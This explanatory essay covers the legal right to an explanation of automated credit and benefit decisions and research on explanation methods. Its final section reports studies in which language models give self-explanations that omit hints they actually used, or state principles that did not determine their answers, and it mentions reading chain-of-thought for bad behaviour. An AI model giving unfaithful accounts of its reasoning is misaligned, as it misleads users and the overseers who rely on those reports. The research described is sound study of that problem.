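In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not justifying its failure to do so. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined because it considered that D&B had said enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what D&B had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

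### The dispute over Articles 15 and 22

The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

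The restriction on solely automated decisions is older than the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone. The United Kingdom has relaxed the restriction, and since February 2026 has permitted most automated decisions with significant effects as long as there are safeguards.

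Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a company whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and learn what the processing means for them.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a right by itself. Legal scholars therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Sceptics pointed out that lawmakers had left explanations out of the binding list in Article 22, and argued that "the logic involved" might mean a general description of the system that was the same for everybody. Supporters replied that people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons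 for it, so information that leaves out the reasons isn't "meaningful". *The Right to Explanation of a Credit Score*, a law journal article, calls the right one of the "most contentiously discussed topics" in EU data protection law.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A further difficulty in CK's case was that the operator had refused the contract, while D&B had only supplied a score. The German credit agency SCHUFA had relied on the same distinction in an earlier case. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the facts it had used and their weights, and said that its clients made the decisions.

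SCHUFA's method resembles clustering in that it assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics. The agency then predicts that she will behave as the group did. An applicant can't argue that she was assigned to the wrong group unless she knows what defines it.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it lacks the information.

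This ruling affects whether an agency may calculate scores at all, as well as whether it must explain them. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, so an agency whose scores determine the outcome needs a legal basis for calculating them.

The right still applies only if someone has made a decision. In a case before Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a customer's score. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, since a bad one could have led the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that order because nobody had established whether the company had made any decision about the customer. People who only suspect that a score is hurting them therefore first have to find an instance where they were refused something.

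The word "solely" also limits the right. Rijo cites guidelines from European data protection authorities that say human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. But if the employee weighs the score against other evidence, the decision falls outside the article, even though the applicant may not understand it any better.

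### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice sided with supporters of a right to an explanation. It began by comparing translations of the GDPR, all of which are equally binding. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch has a word for "useful" and the Romanian one for "relevant", and the judges decided that the information must be all three. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish one for "principles", and the Court included both in its definition. A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result, in a concise and easily understood form.

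The Court's main argument was that the purpose of the information is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore found a "genuine right to an explanation" covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It credited this point to Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), whose opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* advised the judges before they ruled.

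According to the judgment, the explanation must let a person understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", which fits the requirement to explain the procedure. A company has this duty even if its system is complex. The Court did not require interpretable models, but a company that calculates scores from a short table of points will find it much easier to comply than one that has to reconstruct how a black-box model reached its output.

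The Court also ruled out two ways of answering. Sending someone a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. This matters because an expert appointed by the Vienna court had drawn up a much more technical list. The expert wanted D&B to give CK:

- the personal data behind each factor in her score;
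- the mathematical formula;
- the value that she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everybody aged 25 to 34 gets the same rating.

The Court neither adopted nor rejected this list. It ruled only that a formula by itself is not enough, and quoted the authorities' guidelines, which say that a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. The third item seems closest to what the judges wanted, since a low value for one factor would show CK which factor to check.

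The Court suggested that credit profiles could be explained by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the example with three factors, D&B could say that any address rated 20 or higher would have been enough. The applicant might then discover that D&B had an old address on file, or object that where she lives is poor evidence of whether she pays her bills. She could use the information to contest the refusal even if she did not intend to move.

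National authorities and courts have read the judgment as demanding. Two weeks later, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the financial services industry that a general description of credit scoring would probably not suffice and that every answer must address the individual case. The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, went further. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) required a credit agency to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight. The court also accepted that a person may claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring causes.

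However, some inputs may stay hidden. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports a second ruling by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which held that the macroeconomic statistics in a scoring algorithm are not personal data in themselves and overturned an order to disclose them. If one of these statistics were the unemployment rate in a customer's district, she could perhaps learn that her address had counted against her without seeing the rate.

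### Trade secrets go to an authority or a court

Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever an answer would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country can't decide this in advance for all cases. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's data.

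PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes how Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied this to a different complaint in May 2025. A credit agency claimed that its scoring method was secret, but it never specified which parts were and didn't submit them despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

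This seems a sensible compromise, because an official can examine a formula without revealing it to the company's competitors. But it assumes that the authority has staff who can understand the formula. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to work out what D&B should disclose.

### When a company buys the score

A 2025 decision by the Datenschutzbehörde suggests that, after SCHUFA, a company cannot refer every question to the agency that sold it the score. In the case, described in datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, a man applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870, and the authority found that no human had taken part in the rejection.

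The authority held that both companies had failed in their duties to inform him. It accepted that the energy supplier could use automated screening because the supplier was deciding on a contract, but KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no legal authorisation and no consent. The decision, which the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published, lists three breaches by the agency: it made an automated decision about him, did not tell him, and did not properly answer his request for information. KSV1870 may no longer calculate scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents.

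For loans, the European Parliament and Council's newer Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), puts the duty to explain on the lender. It has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must say so without delay, mention any automated processing and explain how to contest the decision. Lenders must also tell consumers when they base a personalised offer on automated processing, according to a summary by the US Library of Congress (2023).

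The directive covers some decisions that Article 22 doesn't, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, not rest on it alone. The right still applies if a bank employee considers the score carefully. But the directive covers only consumer credit, so it probably would not have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract.

A lender can hardly explain a score it doesn't understand, so it will have to get the reasons from its supplier. The simplest solution is for the lender to buy scores only if each one comes with the factors that lowered it and the changes that would have raised it. Lenders have more power to insist on this than applicants do.

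The GDPR places its duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which doesn't include every developer. SCHUFA and D&B both built their scoring systems and calculated scores for individuals. A software company that sells a bank a scoring model but never handles applicants' data would probably owe applicants no explanation under the GDPR, though other laws, such as the EU AI Act, impose duties on developers.

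### The fine against Uber

In August 2026, the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced in *Automated decisions* that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and drivers could not earn money through Uber while suspended. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that persistently low ratings had led to automatic, permanent deactivation.

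The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations and called the fine disproportionate. It said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

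The fine covers both the automated decisions and Uber's failure to inform drivers about them, so it doesn't show how large a fine for a bad explanation alone would be. Two other fines give a better idea. In December 2023 the Dutch authority had fined Uber €10 million for not informing drivers properly. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because, according to datenschutz notizen, it had given rejected credit card applicants boilerplate answers.

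### Checking that an explanation is true

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation has to be faithful as well as plausible, so a bank that gives a convincing but false reason would break the law. But the Court of Justice set no test of faithfulness and did not say how much a company may simplify, even though a concise explanation has to leave something out. It is also unclear whether an explanation from a post-hoc method like LIME describes the procedure "actually applied" or only something that behaves similarly.

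The Vienna court had asked whether people must be able to verify what a company tells them. It feared that the right would otherwise be useless, since a company could give false information. Its expert had suggested that D&B provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check whether hers was consistent with them.

The Court of Justice answered only part of this question. It said that another part of Article 15 lets people check whether the personal data about them are correct. If D&B had given the operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see that profile and to get an explanation of how D&B had arrived at it. But the Court did not say that she must be able to test the explanation herself.

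An authority or court could do so for her. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, so they could change one fact in an applicant's record, run the model again and see whether the result changes as the company said it would. But the judgment does not make such checks routine. A company that claims a trade secret has to submit material for examination, but one that gives a plausible but false explanation makes no such claim and may never attract attention.

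Somebody must therefore complain, and they need a reason to be suspicious first. CK had one because she had received both a very good score and a refusal. In the case the Federal Administrative Court decided in May 2025, the agency had denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings it emerged that the agency had sent companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018. He had filed his complaint in December 2018, almost six and a half years before the court ordered the agency to explain.

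## Explaining denials of housing and food aid

CK could not see how D&B had calculated her score. US benefit programmes publish their rules, yet a correct explanation of a refusal can still be useless to the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing. The family has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in, and under the federal rules either fact alone bars admission.

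Arunkumar V gave the rules and the application to a small language model, Gemma-4-12B, and prompted it to explain the denial. The output correctly attributed the denial to assets above the limit and cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention a second obstacle, the family's home. If the family brings its assets below $100,000 and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

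### When following an explanation can change the decision

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. The last condition rules out advice such as applying for a different grant.

In this test, a reason is a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal whatever else is true of the applicant. Let C be the facts that an explanation cites, leaving out those that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

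$$C \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every reason } R$$

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason for the denial. If it cites no fact from a reason, that reason still applies after the person has changed everything the explanation mentions. The family's two reasons share no facts, so its explanation has to mention both the assets and the home.

A reason for denial can also combine several facts. For example, SNAP, the food aid programme, excludes people who study at least half-time and don't qualify for a student exemption. An explanation can cite either fact, because changing either one would remove the reason. If the student's income is also too high, the explanation must mention that too.

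To test language models, Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that return an exact decision. Three cover food aid, public housing and federal student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. The test used 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with only one from each set, 420 in all. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of these denials under various instructions. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also listed the facts by hand for 200 explanations, and the program's result was the same for 95% of them.

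In six of the seven systems, citing a single reason was almost never enough when there were several. The exception was a set of access rules in which every reason involved the user's role, so any complete reason included a fact shared by all the others. In the housing rules, 96% of the possible denials had more than one reason. That figure is based on counting every combination of facts equally, so it doesn't measure how many real families are denied for more than one reason.

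### Why checking the reasons missed the problem

Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant with another refusal. Checks of whether the reasons were correct could not identify these explanations. Arunkumar V scored each check on how well it separated usable explanations from useless ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking whether an explanation gave a true reason scored 0.93 for denials with one reason, but 0.49 for denials with several.

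Language models used as judges had the same trouble. Three judges rated whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings separated usable explanations from useless ones only slightly better than chance. Arunkumar V also asked the judges whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. On that question the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 but the weakest only 0.67, so an agency would have to test its judge before relying on it.

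The most capable commercial models, known as frontier models, gave recourse-valid explanations in 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons. Small open models, which anyone can download, managed 23% to 70%. The results got worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
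| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Adding one sentence that told the models to name every rule that caused the denial raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Letting models reason before they answered also helped. Asking three of the models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. Those three models did best, averaging 95%, when the prompt included a complete list of reasons calculated from the rules. An agency that already runs its rules as a program could therefore have the program find the reasons and use a language model only to put them into words.

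These percentages are optimistic, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid even if the reader would have to guess the right change. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, 37% to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, depending on the model. But when Arunkumar V applied only the changes the models had suggested, the request succeeded in 8% to 56% of cases.

Some applicants can't do anything to qualify. Facts that a person can't reasonably change, such as immigration status, were enough for a refusal in 45% of the food-aid denials with several reasons and 86% of the housing denials with several reasons. An honest explanation for these applicants would include the fact that no change will help. Arunkumar V did not measure how often the models' explanations included it.

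These failures occurred even though the rules were fully readable and included in the models' prompts, so opacity did not cause them. An interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends would make it easier to calculate every reason, but somebody would still have to include them all in the letter. US credit rules could discourage this. They require lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and official guidance advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. As Arunkumar V points out, a lender can follow that guidance and still leave out a reason that is enough on its own for a refusal.

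### Counterfactuals, LIME, Shapley values and Anchors

Benefit rules are written as a list of conditions. A credit model trained on data about past borrowers usually has no such list, so a post-hoc method has to derive an explanation from the model's outputs.

Of all the changes that would have flipped an output, a counterfactual explanation ideally gives the smallest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. To compare changes in different features, they divide each by how much that feature typically varies:

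$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the altered version, and MAD_k is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. If MAD_k is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, earning £15,000 more counts as a change of 1.5 and owing £4,000 less counts as a change of 2. The method would therefore suggest the higher income, although many applicants would find it easier to pay off the debt. Rudin raised the same problem, and Wachter and colleagues address it by offering several counterfactuals. They also suggest that a lender could promise to approve the loan if the applicant makes the stated change by a certain date.

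Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, used the method on a model that sorted internet messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. For a text, LIME's artificial items are versions of the message with random words deleted. Its simple model gives each word a weight for how far it pushed the output up or down, and LIME chooses the weights so as to minimise

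$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where f(z) is the model's output for version z, g(z) is the sum of the weights of the words that remain, and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. The model was right for 94% of new messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this knows that the model will probably fail on messages from elsewhere.

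Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an output among the features that produced it. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. In an example from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, a sickness score is 0 without symptoms, 5 with either a fever or a cough, and 2 with both. For a patient who has both, adding the fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding it after the cough lowers it from 5 to 2:

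$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 5) = 1$$

The fever and the cough each get 1, which adds up to the score of 2. Lundberg and Lee found that when people divided up such scores themselves, their answers were much closer to Shapley values than to LIME's. But a reader could easily conclude from the fever's positive value that this patient's score would fall without the fever, when it would actually rise to 5.

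The Anchors method finds a short list of conditions that keep the output the same whatever else changes. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines a list's precision as how often similar inputs that meet its conditions get the same output. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), four words from a restaurant review had a precision of 0.97, so the model would almost certainly classify a review containing all four as positive. In the housing case, "net assets above $100,000" is a perfect anchor, because the agency refuses everyone who meets that condition. The method could therefore give the family the same incomplete explanation that Gemma gave.

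### An error nearby does not prove that a decision was wrong

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as adapt to them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, May 2026) argues that counterfactuals are much weaker evidence than many researchers assume. Even when a counterfactual conflicts with common sense, it can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case.

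Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Refusing an applicant is wrong if her true chance, given the facts the bank considers, is at least 50%. In a stronger sense, the refusal is wrong if she would have repaid. They leave aside whether 50% is a fair threshold.

A decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that the tree would have approved a loan of 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for 38 more would turn a refusal into an approval, so at least one of the two decisions is probably wrong. But the counterfactual doesn't show which. If the applicant was a bad risk, the tree was right to refuse the smaller loan and would have been wrong to approve the larger one.

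The tree was a poor model. It was correct for 68% of the test applicants, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. A bank that saw this counterfactual should check its model, whatever the bank decides about the applicant.

LIME's result for the same person was also odd, because it gave the amount requested a positive weight, as if larger loans were safer. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a result can occur even when the model decides every nearby case correctly. Suppose applicants have a rating between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying. A faulty model gives someone rated 0.6 an 80% chance, and its estimate falls as the rating rises. LIME correctly shows this backwards trend. But the model approves everyone rated between 0.5 and 0.7, and those decisions are right because each applicant's true chance of repaying is at least 50%.

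With Anchors, the conflict is between the model's rule and an expert's. In the researchers' example, a model refused everyone who had certain types of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. If an expert knows that people with enough savings are good risks even for long loans, the model must be wrong about 10 of the 83 people in the training data whom its rule covered, because those 10 had such savings. An applicant without enough savings can't conclude anything from this about her own refusal. If she has enough and the expert is right, the refusal was wrong, but it is the expert's knowledge that proves this, and the anchor shows only that the model ignored her savings.

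The intuitions can also be mistaken. For example, a bank may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, although they differ by only a year.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to reverse a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models, which Rudin's Rashomon sets make likely. Suppose a bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting numbers, and 30 of them approve an applicant while 70 refuse her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

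$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

This is a good reason for the bank to look at her case again, but it seems too weak to justify a reversal by itself, since most of the models still refuse her. Agreement among all 100 models wouldn't prove that the refusal was right either, because they were trained on the same records and could share a mistake.

An applicant has a stronger case when the data are incorrect. A bank's file might include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves this and the model approves her after the correction, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and try different inputs.

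The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, for example, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an extra fact will not, on average, increase the number of mistakes made by a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available facts. In practice, a bank has no model that includes every fact an applicant might bring, so she has to persuade an employee that hers matters.

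All this would be expensive. A bank would have to train many models, answer individual submissions and perhaps reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't help people contest its decisions, it perhaps shouldn't automate those decisions. They also argue that the GDPR already entitles people to this evidence, a broader right than the Court of Justice spelled out in CK's case.

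Disagreement between models doesn't matter for public housing, because the law sets the rules. But the agency may have incorrect data or have overlooked something. For example, the family might have sold its home before applying, or might qualify for one of the exceptions for homeowners. An explanation that mentions only the assets gives the family no reason to check either point. Leaving out a reason therefore makes a decision harder to contest as well as harder to change.

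### Letting people choose the counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, August 2026) distinguishes between evidence that is enough to start a review and evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. This distinction makes the objection to counterfactuals less damaging. The odd result for the 38 extra in the German credit data doesn't prove that the applicant deserved the loan, but it could reasonably lead the bank to review her case.

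Huang and Grote think the right counterfactual can meet the lower standard, especially in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests in hiring. To argue that the tests had kept him from getting an interview, he would have needed to know that better results would have got him one. He would still have had to show that his illness had lowered his results and had little effect on his ability to do the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that could help with the second point, but another applicant given the same counterfactual might not have such evidence.

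An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how a counterfactual can expose discrimination. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for the smallest change that would bring a Black student's prediction to the average, and it always included changing the student's race to white. This proves that the predictions for these students depended on race. However, race may have affected a prediction even when the smallest change involves only exam scores.

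A company that chooses which counterfactuals to provide can therefore leave out the embarrassing ones. It can also do this unintentionally, because a person who wants to adapt needs to hear about things she can change, whereas discrimination usually concerns things she can't. Checking race and sex separately isn't enough, since a model might reject a woman of colour whom it would have accepted only if she had been both white and a man. Two such characteristics give three combinations of changes to test, and five give 31.

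Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals a poor tool for finding simple data errors. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, so it would be easier for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they are correct.

To make counterfactuals more useful for contesting decisions, they propose letting people choose the questions. A rejected applicant could ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions. Behm, for example, could have asked about the personality test and then about anything else he suspected. Many people would not know what to ask, so a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help them.

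Huang and Grote haven't tested this, and they acknowledge several drawbacks. Case workers need salaries, and well-off applicants may be better able to use the answers to game the system. The number of questions has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. A strict limit would also make the case worker more important, since an applicant with only five questions could not test all 31 combinations.

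## Language models explaining their own answers

Arunkumar V could check explanations of benefit denials because a program could apply the published rules. When a language model itself judges, for example, that a patient probably has heart disease, there are no such rules to check its explanation against. A user can still ask the model for its reasons, and it will nearly always give some. Researchers call this a self-explanation. It is easy to get, can cover any subject and needs no separate method like LIME. But the model produces it in the same way as any other text, so it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

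### Hints that models used without mentioning them

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts to push language models towards particular answers, then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the hints. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A, but switches to B when the words "Hint: B" are added to the prompt. Only the hint has changed, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. The models' explanations often justified the new answer without mentioning the hint. In 2025 Anthropic found the same problem in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers also read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of bad behaviour.

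A hint test works only if the hint changes the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models increasingly ignore such hints. An explanation that leaves out an ignored hint is accurate, but researchers learn nothing from it about how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

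### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, it should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. They measure this in four steps:

1. A language model answers a yes-or-no question about a record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
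2. The researchers pick another record from the same data that differs in one or two facts.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the new question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is called normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

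$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. Suppose a model answers that a 62-year-old man has heart disease, and explains that his age was decisive. The new record is the same except that the man is 45. Without the explanation, the predictor has little reason to expect a different answer, but with it the predictor will expect "no". If the model does answer "no", the explanation has helped. If the predictor gets 70 out of 100 such cases right without explanations and 79 with them, the NSG is 9/30, or 0.3, which means the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means they make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they mislead.

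The result depends on which new questions the researchers choose. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer has to know what the model assumes a dollar bill weighs, which a faithful explanation of the first answer would not mention. In other tests, researchers inserted random words or had a language model edit the question, which could produce descriptions of medically impossible patients. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using real records that differed only slightly. They collected 7,000 pairs from seven data sets covering three illnesses, income, employees who might resign, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

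### How much the explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used five models as predictors, including some of the 18. Every model's explanations improved the predictions. The NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. Explanations were most useful for diabetes, with an average NSG of 42.8%, and least useful for the moral dilemmas, at 6%. In the Qwen 3 family, which ranges from very small to medium-sized models, larger models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

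Some explanations were worse than none. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, among the ten models for which they list a rate. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should go straight, explaining that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it answered that the car should swerve. The men died both times, so the stated principle can't have determined the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

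Most of the misleading explanations did not fit the pattern of a hidden social bias, although this case looks like one. In the income data, they were more common when the new record had a different education level or occupation, but not when it had a different race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble putting complicated reasons into words.

They also tested whether it matters that a model explains itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and calculated the NSG again:

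| Model family | Own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the outside model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, had an advantage too. The advantage is small, however, because outside explanations scored 88% to 95% as high as models' own. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

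### Predicting behaviour without describing the mechanism

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. Suppose a model's answers about heart disease depend on whether a patient gets chest pain during exercise, but its explanations cite age. If older patients in the data usually have this pain and younger ones usually don't, someone who relies on the explanations will often predict the model's answers correctly, but will be wrong about a young patient who has the pain. Conversely, a list of every calculation in the network would describe the mechanism perfectly, but no reader could use it to predict the answers.

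The outside models had no access to the first model's internal calculations, so their explanations can't have been reports of those calculations. Yet they scored almost as well as the first model's own explanations. A high NSG therefore isn't good evidence that an explanation describes the calculations behind an answer.

Predicting a model's answers is enough for an applicant who wants to know what would change a decision, but not for a developer who has to find the cause of an error or an auditor who suspects that the model relies on a forbidden reason. As with the post-hoc methods that Rudin criticised, an applicant also can't tell from an average score whether her own explanation is misleading. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may not give enough assurance where safety is at stake. They tested models with no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and their main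 results cover only questions with two possible answers.

### Do the usual tests suit language models?

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. They doubt that a language model has any information about the process that produced its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and because models tend to agree with users, they may give the reasons users expect.

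One objection to tests of language models' explanations is that the models are unstable. The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. So if a researcher changes one word and the answer changes, the word's meaning may not be the cause. Another objection is that artificial test questions may contain patterns that a model can exploit to pass.

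Some of these objections also apply to simulatability, which Herrewijnen and colleagues leave out of their discussion. To measure the effect of inconsistent answers, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer. Its NSG would have been 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations, and 91% for the largest Gemma 3 model, compared with 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The objection about artificial questions has less force here because the researchers used fixed templates to put real records into words.

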